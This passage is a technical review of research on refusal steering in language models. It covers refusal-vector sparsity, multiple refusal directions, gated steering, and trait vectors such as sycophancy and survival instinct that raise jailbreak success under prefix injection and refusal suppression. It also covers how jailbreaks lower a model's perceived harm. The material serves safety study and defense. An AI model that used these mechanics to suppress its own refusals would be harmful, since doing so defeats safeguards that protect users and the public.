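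A residual-stream vector has thousands of entries. When the researchers set the less influential ones to zero, most of the effect survived until they had removed about 85% of the entries on Gemma, 88% on Qwen and 96% on Llama. For one Llama vector, keeping just 9 of 3,072 entries limited the loss on one test set to about 5%. Random deletion also did little damage until about 40% of the entries were gone, so the refusal signal is redundant. Overall similarity to the refusal direction is therefore a poor test for hidden refusal, because a vector at nearly a right angle to that direction might still contain the few entries that matter.

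Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, found a similar concentration when they removed the refusal direction instead of adding it. Most of the effect came from 28–48% of the earlier components.

### One refusal or several

Models refuse requests for reasons other than danger, such as a missing detail or a task beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

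Adding any of these directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused. The researchers used 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. When they steered Gemma 2 9B along the direction for crime or for hate speech, it refused every prompt, harmful or harmless. Most of the reported rates are too close to 100% to show which directions have stronger effects. One exception was Llama 3 8B, which refused 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones when steered along the direction for incomplete questions, so the effect was weaker but still not selective for harmful prompts.

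The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human. The direction from incomplete questions turned refusals into short expressions of confusion. An SAE analysis suggested that this happens because the 11 kinds of refusal share a core set of features, but each also has some features tied to its own subject or style.

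Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the wording of a model's refusals with little change in how often it refused. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT prompts asking for its hidden instructions, which it already refuses to reveal, and added the direction for harmful content. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but expressions such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. A reply that calls a request harmful is therefore weak evidence that the model judged it harmful. The test used only ten prompts, though all ten showed the shift.

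The same study tested whether clamping groups of 250 SAE features would induce refusal on 50 harmless questions. The group associated with harmful content produced 8 refusals, including one that described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous. The group associated with questions about the model itself produced 7. Random groups produced none in 150 trials, although those trials used the same 50 questions three times. Both associated groups therefore produced clearly more refusals than the random ones, but 8 refusals out of 50 gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 29%, which is too wide to tell the two groups apart.

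Removing features affected refusals less uniformly. When Khindkar and Povarova zeroed the harmful-content features, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, while refusal to reveal hidden instructions stayed at 100%. Zeroing the other group cut refusal to reveal instructions to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. A judge also rated how fully the model complied, on a scale from 0 to 5. Zeroing the harmful-content features had an effect of 0.85 points (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50), while zeroing the other group had an effect of 0.20 points (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55, which includes zero). With the other group zeroed, many replies changed from formal refusals to deflections, and the model revealed little more than before.

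Joad and colleagues also found that removing a direction had a more specific effect than adding one. On a mixed set of refused prompts, removing any one of their 11 directions turned at most 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, while removing a direction built from all the categories turned 81%. For Llama, the figures were at most 39% and 70%. Qwen's results were less consistent. Removing a single direction turned between 1% and 74% of its refusals into answers, and removing the combined direction turned 87%.

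Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety look alike in text. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared them using 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. One prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise unanswerable, another asks for something real but sensitive, and each has a nearly identical control that the model answers. Subtracting the activations for the controls from those for the refused prompts gives a direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. The study also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them, but this adds no evidence because it follows from the cosine similarity (√((1 + 0.70)/2) = 0.92).

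The overlap between the two kinds of refusal was uneven. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls reached 81–86% accuracy on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to each kind appeared mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues propose that the model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the pattern might be less clear in borderline cases.

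*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the single control has limits. It defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it, with little gain from adding more. A steered reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and showed the intended behaviour. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction came close to the maximum on both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Different ways of choosing that direction worked about equally well, which fits the shared circuits that Cheng and colleagues found.

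Even five directions did not reliably control what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts, where the model refused harmless requests because it had been instructed to refuse everything. The difference between these results and those for safety refusal may come partly from how the directions were built. The safety directions came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, while the general ones came from contrasting refusing and compliant replies to the same prompt.

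Most of this evidence fits an explanation in which several triggers start one shared refusal process. Some internal signals respond to danger, others to a missing fact or a question about the model itself. Each influences the refusal's wording, but adding any of them starts the same process, which is why 11 directions behave like one when researchers add them. Removing one signal leaves the others able to start the process.

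Khindkar and Povarova instead favor two separate circuits, because their two groups of features began to matter at different depths. But the self-reference group had little effect on compliance at any layer they tested. At the last layer, removing the harmful-content features also weakened refusal to reveal hidden instructions by 0.65 points (interval 0.05 to 1.35), as expected if both kinds of refusal share a late stage. One general control that produces differently worded refusals better describes the refusal that steering adds, at least in models of about 9 billion parameters or fewer, the sizes these studies used. This description may not apply to a model that refuses because it has been told to.

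### Refusal behind a gate

If the control itself is general, any selectivity has to come from deciding when to use it. Many conditional methods follow the form

h' = h + α g(x) r

where r is the refusal vector and g(x) depends on the prompt x. Plain steering sets g(x) = 1 for every prompt. CAST's trigger switches it between 0 and 1, and AdaSteer varies the strength of the push with the input. AlphaSteer, one of the methods that *ALTSTEER* reviews, builds the condition into the steering itself. It learns a matrix Δ and uses h' = h + αΔh, with Δh close to zero for harmless activations and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. The constraint does the work that a detector does elsewhere.

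The gate in REINS detects harmful prompts by averaging a prompt's SAE features and comparing the result with a pattern that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the match is strong enough, the gate opens and the full REINS intervention runs. Otherwise, the model answers without steering. The gate opened on 99.3% of harmful test prompts and 4.33% of the matched safe ones.

Those two percentages are almost enough to predict the gated results. Let b₀ be the refusal rate on harmless prompts without steering, b₁ the rate when steering is always on, and p the share of harmless prompts that open the gate. If those prompts are otherwise typical, the benign refusal rate with the gate is

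b = (1 − p) b₀ + p b₁

With b₀ = 3.67%, b₁ = 22.33% and p = 4.33%, this gives 4.5%, and Ding and colleagues measured 4.67%. The same calculation for harmful answers to harmful prompts gives 26.7%, the same as they measured.

In the earlier case of a trigger combined with a vector that only causes refusal, the formula gives a benign refusal rate under 8% even if the vector makes the model refuse every prompt it is applied to (b₁ = 100%). A low rate shows that the trigger is selective, not that steering removed a harmful feature. The trigger's selectivity also shows that the model's activations contain information about which prompts are harmful, but the trigger only detects this information and doesn't remove it.

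The difference matters when a harmful prompt fails to open the gate, because the model then answers as though it had no safeguard. In this experiment, the unsteered model gave harmful answers about 90% of the time. The 99.3% figure also comes from prompts of the same kind as those used to set the gate. In the example pair that Ding and colleagues print, the harmful prompt is a long first-person story about a film campaign and the safe one is a short question about marketing. A gate could learn to separate such pairs partly by style, and might then do worse on a harmful request in plain language or a harmless one with an elaborate story.

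Researchers can test what the vector does by holding the gate open and rerunning the harmless prompts. If the vector only removes a harmful trait, the model should still answer most of them normally. In REINS, holding the gate open means steering every prompt, and this raised refusals of safe prompts from 4.7% to 22.3%.

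## Refusal components in vectors built for other traits

A researcher who steers a model towards sycophancy or openness doesn't intend to change how often it refuses. The vector can do this anyway if it points partly along the refusal direction or partly against it. Let r̂ be the refusal direction scaled to length one. Any steering vector v is the sum of two parts at right angles to each other:

v = (v·r̂) r̂ + v⊥

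The dot product v·r̂ is the component of the steering vector v along the unit refusal direction r̂. Adding mv to the residual stream therefore adds m(v·r̂) along that direction, whatever trait v was built for. When the multiplier m is positive, a positive v·r̂ should make the model refuse more and a negative one should make it refuse less. Steering away from the trait, with a negative m, should reverse these effects. Cosine similarity, (v·r̂)/‖v‖, measures the same overlap independently of v's length.

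If steering with a vector built for some desirable trait reduces harmful answers, the vector's overlap with refusal could produce that result even if the trait contributed nothing.

### Nine traits in six models

In March 2026, Li and colleagues looked for overlap between refusal and vectors built for other traits. They steered Llama 2 and Gemma at 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion, all chat models from 2023 or 2024. Their vectors covered nine traits with no explicit tie to refusal: sycophancy, openness, self-awareness, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. To build each vector, they ran the model on multiple-choice questions, once with the answer letter that expresses the trait and once with the other letter, and averaged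 the difference in activations at the answer letter.

They applied each vector with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5 and gave the models 100 harmful requests. Each request came in a plain form and in two simple jailbreak templates (prefix injection and refusal suppression). GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible, with "safe" covering both refusals and harmless answers. The attack success rate excludes incomprehensible replies, which made up less than 5% of the total in nearly every run and so explain little of the results below.

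On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The effects were much larger with the templates, ranging from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, while steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Negative multipliers roughly reversed these effects. A trait's moral appeal is evidently a poor guide to its effect on the attack success rate, since the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made the models look safer.

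The cosines fit the pattern better. Li and colleagues extracted a refusal direction for each model with the method of Arditi and colleagues, and found that vectors which raised attack success tended to point against it, while vectors which lowered attack success tended to point along it. To measure the relationship, they first computed how fast attack success changes with the multiplier:

slope(v) = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

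Here ASR is the attack success rate in per cent. They then fitted a line for each model:

slope(v) = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂)

With prefix injection, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variance in slope in five of the six models. For Qwen 14B, γ₁ was −181, so a vector whose cosine is 0.1 higher lowers the attack success rate by about 18 more points for each unit of the multiplier.

Qwen 3B is the exception, with an R² of 0.02 under prefix injection. Steering changed its attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average in that condition, which left almost nothing for the cosine to explain. Its R² was 0.66 on plain requests and 0.88 under refusal suppression.

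Each regression uses very few vectors, probably nine. The paper gives no sample size, but it lists nine traits, and its p-values match nine data points. With nine independent points, a correlation of −0.93 has a 95% interval from about −0.70 to −0.99, so the true R² could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The six models are also not six independent tests, because they share the same nine traits and four belong to one family. Li and colleagues describe the cosines as falling into two groups, and a line through two clusters can fit well even if the cosine predicts little within either one.

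They also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, because γ₁ gets steeper with size. Under prefix injection, γ₁ goes from −125 to −193 among the three larger Qwen models, but on plain requests it stays between −20 and −29 for all four Qwen sizes. The cosine ignores vector length, so longer vectors in the larger models could produce a steeper line even if those models are no more sensitive.

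Steering changed how often the models refused harmless requests, in the direction that a refusal explanation predicts. The Qwen models refused fewer of these requests as the researchers steered harder towards self-awareness, whose vector points against refusal, and the refusal rate rose sharply as they steered towards opposition to LGBTQ rights. The apparent safety gain from the second vector therefore did not come from refusing only harmful requests. The comparison covers only two vectors, chosen from opposite ends of the range.

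### Removing the component

A correlation can't show that the refusal component does the work, so Li and colleagues applied the formula for directional ablation to each vector and steered with what was left:

v⊥ = v − (v·r̂) r̂

If the refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the steering vector is v = (5, 0), then v·r̂ = 3. Subtracting the component along r̂ gives v⊥ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). This vector has length 4, down from 5, and no component along r̂, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. The subtraction changes only the steering vector and leaves the model's own activity along the refusal direction in place.

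If the refusal component caused the whole effect, steering with v⊥ should leave the attack success rate almost unchanged. Li and colleagues averaged the absolute change over all traits and multipliers. The last column averages the reduction over plain requests and both templates.

| Model | R², prefix injection | Average change before removal (points), prefix injection | After removal | Reduction over all three conditions |
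|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.02 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 11% |
| Llama 7B | 0.87 | 2.82 | 2.13 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 5.64 | 4.69 | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.85 | 13.45 | 11.18 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.91 | 20.64 | 17.43 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.88 | 12.74 | 10.21 | 19% |

Between 75% and 89% of the effect remained. For Qwen 14B, the model with the strongest correlation, steering still changed attack success by 17 points on average.

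The removed component was probably very small compared with its share of the effect. The non-zero multipliers have an average size of 1, so if the effect is proportional to the cosine, a typical vector for Qwen 14B had a cosine of about 20.6/181 = 0.11 with the refusal direction. Removing a component of that size shortens the vector by less than 1%, yet the effect under prefix injection shrank by 16%. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the shortening alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Li and colleagues did not test this by subtracting a vector of the same length in a random direction. Their result supports a causal role for the refusal component, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

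### Why the correlation can be strong and removal weak

R² measures how closely the effects track the cosine across vectors, not how much of each effect passes through r̂. Suppose every vector has a component a along r̂ and a component b along some other direction, b is always twice a, and steering changes attack success by −50a − 100b points. Because b rises and falls with a, these invented vectors would give an R² close to 1. But removing a would reduce each effect by only 20%, for example from −25 points to −20 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Both results are much like those for the real vectors.

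The two tests also use different outcomes. The slope compares the two ends of the multiplier range, so if steering in both directions raised attack success by 20 points, the slope would be zero while the average change would be 20. This matters less for the models Li and colleagues tested, where opposite signs had roughly opposite effects. But in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with three trait vectors, and the success rate of one automated jailbreak rose by an average of 12.7 points at a multiplier of −1 and 14.3 points at +1. A fixed push along or against refusal should have opposite effects at the two signs, so it can't account for both increases.

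Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the part of the effect that remains after r̂ is removed, but test neither. One is that refusal has more than one dimension, so v⊥ can be at right angles to r̂ and still overlap with other refusal directions. Cheng and colleagues' circuit tracing makes this plausible, since they found that refusal vectors with cosines as low as 0.10 acted through nearly the same edges. The other is that the projection removes r̂ from the vector at the layer of injection, but later layers compute nonlinear functions of the altered stream and may write a refusal component back into it. A researcher could check this by steering with v⊥ and measuring activations along the refusal direction at each later layer. Under either explanation, the remaining effect would still come from refusal.

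The effect could also come from something that accompanies refusal. Because r̂ comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, it may also encode how harmful a prompt is. A vector that points against r̂ might then raise attack success by making the model represent requests as less harmful, and so refuse fewer of them. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights is an obvious candidate for the reverse effect. It comes from a contrast between hostile and tolerant opinions, so it may share a component for offensive content with r̂. The benign refusal rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that represents harmless questions as harmful would also refuse more of them.

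*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this reading with vectors built from benign data. One vector was meant to reduce needless refusals and another to make the model answer in JSON, a structured data format. On plain harmful requests, the first raised the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. This vector contrasts compliance with refusal, so its effect is not surprising, but the JSON vector also raised the rate for Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. The researchers then drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts in a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 30. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%.

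The map is weaker evidence than it appears from those percentages. It was made with t-SNE, which distorts distances to fit many dimensions into two. Layer 30 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where the activations may reflect the coming reply as much as any judgement of the request. Since the unsteered model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, the "harmless side" of the line is also the side where it is usually about to comply. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal usually begins, but this would happen with either a specific mechanism or a general shift toward refusal.

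A better test would include separate refusal and harmfulness directions in the regression, one for each explanation. The refusal direction could come from contrasting replies to the same prompts, as in *PatchBench*. If the vectors' cosines with the two directions are closely correlated, nine vectors would be too few to separate their effects. On current evidence, extra dimensions of refusal seem the most likely source of much of the remaining effect, because Cheng and colleagues directly demonstrated such hidden overlap. But Li and colleagues didn't measure how much of this overlap their trait vectors contain.

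### A vector with the same trait and less harm

Li and Kasneci, two of the researchers from the first study, published a follow-up in August 2026 that gives up on the standard refusal direction. Their method, constrained ablation, learns a separate direction b to remove from each trait vector. (They abbreviate it CAST, the name of the unrelated trigger method described earlier.) After removal, it stretches the vector back to its original length:

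ṽ = v − (v·b) b, v* = ṽ ‖v‖ / ‖ṽ‖

An optimiser looks for the b that best protects refusal on harmful prompts, under two constraints. On prompts that elicit the trait, the new vector's output must stay close to the original vector's. On harmless prompts, refusal must not rise above the level of the unsteered model. For the safety objective, Li and Kasneci compare how the unsteered model (p) and the steered model (q) distribute probability over a small set R of tokens common in refusals:

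D(p‖q) = Σ_{s∈R} p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

They average this over the first four tokens of a reply. The sum can become negative if the steered model is more likely than the unsteered one to produce those tokens, so the optimiser can reduce it further by raising refusal above its original level. The method therefore favours restoring or increasing refusal on harmful prompts and capping it on harmless ones, rather than holding it constant.

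Vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness were tested under seven conditions, one with plain requests and six with jailbreaks. Three of the jailbreaks were not used in the optimisation. The table shows mean attack success rates with a multiplier of 1.

| Mean attack success rate (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vectors | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
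| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction from the trait vectors undid 13% of the rise in attack success in Qwen 7B, 45% in Qwen 14B and 15% in Llama. Removing the learned direction undid 93% in Llama and more than the whole rise in both Qwen models. The edited vectors largely preserved the trait, which a judge scored from 0 to 10. They kept on average 105% of the original shift in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. On XSTest's harmless questions that sound alarming, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. A vector for short answers, which has no obvious connection with safety, raised attack success in Qwen 7B by 8 points. After editing, it lowered attack success by 12 points and kept the answers as short.

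This is good evidence that a researcher can get the trait without the loss of safety. Li and Kasneci also conclude that the loss comes from a removable component of the original vector. The geometry doesn't support that conclusion, because b can point in any direction and the method restores the length, so v* can be any vector of the original length within 90 degrees of v. Suppose that refusal points along (0, 1) and that v = (1, 0) contains none of it. Removing the component along b = (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.64, 0.48), and rescaling gives (0.8, 0.6). This has a cosine of 0.6 with refusal, so the procedure has added a refusal component.

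General refusal is an easy solution for the optimiser, and the results suggest that the constraints keep the optimiser from relying on it too heavily. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for the corrigibility vector on Llama, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but the benign refusal rate rose by 50 points and the trait score fell by 4. When they dropped only the constraint on harmless prompts, benign refusals still rose by 13 points.

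Added refusal along a single direction doesn't fully explain the constrained vectors' effects either. In Qwen 7B, against the same automated jailbreak as before, they cut attack success by 32 points at a multiplier of −1 and by 19 points at +1. A single refusal component would lower attack success at one sign and raise it at the other, as the original vectors did. The learned directions also differ between traits, with cosines from 0.24 to 0.84. When the researchers removed the average of the three from a sycophancy vector, the rise in attack success fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points, whereas a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. The loss of safety seems to be partly shared between traits and partly specific to each.

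### Truth scores that reward saying nothing

Refusals can also improve a score that doesn't measure harm. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a judge counts "I have no comment" as true because it contains no falsehood. A model that refused every question would have a perfect truth rate, so the benchmark has a second judge for informativeness, which marks such replies as failures.

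Wang, Li and colleagues (*IDEEA*, 2026) applied a truth vector to Llama 2 7B with inference-time intervention, a method that steers selected attention heads. The truth rate rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, while refusals made up 31% of all answers. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 57% to 51%. Judged by the truth rate alone, the intervention would look like a small success, though even that gain is within the variation between test splits.

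The truth vector reduced refusals from the unsteered model's 36.5%, according to the figures Wang and colleagues report, although they describe refusals as having climbed. It still made the answers less useful, because uninformative answers overall rose from 37% to 45%. The change is more striking in Llama 3 8B, where the truth rate rose from 89.1% to 94.9% and refusals fell from 18.7% to 0.3%, yet uninformative answers rose from 20.8% to 27.6%. The vector had replaced refusals with answers that avoided the question in other ways, so a refusal count alone would have made the steered model look more helpful.

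## Steering that changes whether the model judges a request harmful

A direction built by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts may carry two signals, one for how harmful the request is and one for the decision to refuse. One proposal is that the model first represents the request as harmful or harmless, then uses that judgement, along with other cues, to decide whether to refuse. Steering could change the judgement or only the response.

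*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the refusal rate can be the same whether a model's representation of harm is degraded or the model fails to use that representation later. According to the paper, the first problem calls for better safety data and the second for repairing the link between judgement and refusal.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at two token positions. t_inst is the last token of the user's instruction, and t_post is the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that the chat format adds. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the fixed tokens were missing. The model has processed the full request by both positions, so a difference between them reflects what it does with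 the request.

On most prompts harmfulness and refusal go together, and an activation that tracks one also tracks the other. The informative cases are those in which the model misbehaves by accepting a harmful instruction or refusing a harmless one. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to say how best to "sever" one's employment with a company. The researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and of accepted harmless ones, then scored the activation h of each misbehaving case by which average it was closer to:

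s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

At t_inst, the cases grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Accepted harmful instructions tended to score above zero and refused harmless ones below it. At t_post, the cases grouped by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful instructions fell with the harmless ones. Of all the positions tested around the end of the prompt, only t_inst separated both accepted harmful and refused harmless instructions by harmfulness in all three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B). The pattern holds on average, with exceptions, so the models may have accepted some harmful instructions because they misjudged them as harmless.

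Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions, the models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores at t_inst barely changed.

Each position gives a direction by difference-in-means:

v_harm = μ(harmful, t_inst) − μ(harmless, t_inst)

v_ref = μ(refused, t_post) − μ(accepted, t_post)

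On Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. By comparison, the activations of refused instructions have an average cosine of 0.57 with v_ref, and those of accepted instructions have −0.14. But a low cosine is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, as Cheng and colleagues' circuit tracing showed. The two directions also come from different positions, which might store the same information differently.

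*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addressed the second problem by measuring harmfulness and refusal in the first 32 tokens of the reply as well as in the prompt. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt and reply directions lined up for harmfulness and also for refusal, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular to each other. A difference in position alone wouldn't produce that pattern. The separation was weaker around layer 12, where the prompt's harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar and all four directions shared much of the same subspace. Researchers usually steer near the middle of the network, so a refusal vector from there may well carry some of the harmfulness signal.

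Both directions that Zhao and colleagues extracted can make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused 94% of them with v_harm added at layer 9 and 100% with v_ref added at layer 11, so a researcher could not identify the vector from the refusal rate alone. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, v_harm had a much weaker effect than v_ref, perhaps because a judgement of harm is only one input to the decision to refuse.

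### The reply inversion task

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues built a task in which judging a request harmful leads to an affirmative word. They rewrote each instruction as something a user wants to do, then added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. They then added or subtracted each direction and counted how often the model answered "No".

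A vector that changes whether the model judges a request harmful should change its answer to match. A vector that only makes refusal wording more likely should favour "No" when added and "Certainly" when subtracted, whatever the request.

| Request | Steering | Expected if the judgement changes | Expected if only the wording changes | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Shift to "Certainly" |
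| Harmless | Add refusal direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Mostly "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Shift to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Shift to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Mostly "Certainly" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction acts like a change in the model's judgement, while steering along the refusal direction acts like a change in its wording. The second and fifth rows are weaker evidence because the answer doesn't change, which would also happen if the vector had no effect. The third row is better evidence about refusal. If the refusal direction carried a harm signal, subtracting it from a harmless request would give the model no reason to call the request harmful, yet the answer moves to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction shifts answers both ways,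 and it produces refusals on ordinary requests, so it can't simply be pushing the model towards agreeable words.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt. They used the whole prompt because the refusal direction had almost no effect on the model's judgement when added to the instruction alone. That fits their account, but it could also mean that a vector taken from t_post does little at earlier tokens. The main results come from Qwen2. Llama 3 gave consistent results with a differently worded question, which the researchers needed because small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

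### What "No" counts as

On the forum LessWrong, where the researchers posted a summary, a commenter named jamies asked about the "refusal rate" in this task. The rate counts "No" as a refusal, but a model that says "No" has answered the question instead of declining to answer. The refusal direction may therefore push the model towards negative words rather than towards declining, which would weaken the claim that the direction mediates refusal. The commenter didn't think this harmed the main result about the harmfulness direction.

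The researchers confirmed in their reply that the figure shows the rate of "No" and described "refusal" as a functional name. In their view, the direction makes the model produce refusal tokens, and whether those amount to declining depends on the context. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining beyond the words that usually express it. When asked about outputs without the forced choice, Zhao, the paper's first author, said they can be mixed, with some replies ignoring the question and declining while others say something like "No", but he gave no counts.

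The objection is right about the task, since a model forced to choose between two words can't decline. But it doesn't show that the refusal direction only affects negative words, because such vectors produce whole refusals, with reasons, when the model replies freely.

A better test would have the model answer with arbitrary labels, such as A for harmful, B for harmless and C for declining to say, and would shuffle their meanings between prompts. A vector that changes the judgement should make the model more likely to choose whichever letter means harmful, and a vector for declining should do the same for the letter that means declining. A vector that only promotes negative words should have little effect on the letters but should make the model answer "No" to factual questions whose answer is yes. The test would have to apply every vector, including a norm-matched random one, to the same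 tokens.

### Ambiguous requests

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tested how a model interprets a request without relying on "No". They wrote 100 prompts that each had an innocent and a sinister meaning, such as a question about how to silence someone. They built a recognition vector by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. While doing so, they switched off the attention heads most responsible for refusal, which should leave less refusal in the vector. They then counted the replies in which the model took the sinister meaning.

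| Replies out of 100 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinister reading, unsteered | 4 | 27 | 8 |
| Sinister reading, steered | 42 | 74 | 96 |
| Refusals among the steered sinister readings | 4 | 69 | 90 |

Refusals count as sinister readings, so a vector that only added refusal could have produced most of the increases for Mistral and Qwen. In 38 of Llama's 42 sinister readings, by contrast, the model wrote content that fitted the darker meaning and added a warning. Its reading had changed with little increase in refusal, which is hard to explain if harmfulness and refusal are the same signal.

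However, a darker reading doesn't always mean the model has judged something harmful. Half of the prompts asked for a narrative, and in one example steering added the smell of burning trash to a calm scene by the water. A vector for unpleasant subject matter would have the same effect.

An older experiment changed how a model interpreted requests by changing how it represented the user. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 13B with vectors for user traits such as altruism or selfishness. One of the strongest vectors raised the share of adversarial requests the model answered from 39% to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised that share by less than 10% in relative terms. To see why, they copied internal activations for parts of the request into a second prompt that asked the model to explain them. With some of the user vectors, the explanations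 became more charitable, which is fairly direct evidence that the model's interpretation had changed. The vectors had much less effect on harmless requests, but this control group was small, at about a tenth of the prompts.

### Jailbreaks that lower perceived harm

If changing whether a model judges a request harmful can make it refuse, some jailbreaks may succeed by preventing the model from judging the request harmful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with 352 harmful requests and 26 kinds of jailbreak. For each effective kind, they averaged the difference in activations, at the last token of the instruction, between the same requests with and without the jailbreak. Subtracting this vector should undo the jailbreak's shift. They did this at a middle layer, testing each vector on jailbreaks that had already succeeded, mostly of other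 kinds, so the attack success rate without steering is 100%.

A steering vector from one class of jailbreak stopped most of the other classes, which suggests that they share a mechanism. The researchers then built a harmfulness direction, removed it from the vectors and repeated the test to find out how much of that mechanism involved harmfulness.

| Attack success rate after steering (%) | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
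|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2 | 2.3 | 48.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5 | 2.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| MPT 7B | 71.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3 | 0.0 | 58.3 |

The random vectors stopped between 20% and 43% of the jailbreaks, sometimes because the model no longer addressed the question, so the success rate with a random vector is a fairer baseline than 100%. In Vicuna 13B, the jailbreak vectors lowered success by 64 points more than the random vector did, and removing harmfulness raised it again by 46 points, or 72% of that difference. The share was 69% for Vicuna 7B, 73% for Llama 2, 48% for Qwen and 3% for MPT. Harmfulness seems central to the effect in most of these models but nearly irrelevant in MPT.

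This supports the judgement account only to the extent that the harmfulness direction measures perceived harm rather than refusal. Ball and colleagues validated the direction by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal direction would have the same effect. Because the end of an instruction may encode the decision to refuse, they repeated their measurement of perceived harm with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The drops under jailbreaks became smaller in every model except MPT, so part of the drop they first measured was probably a weakening of the refusal signal.

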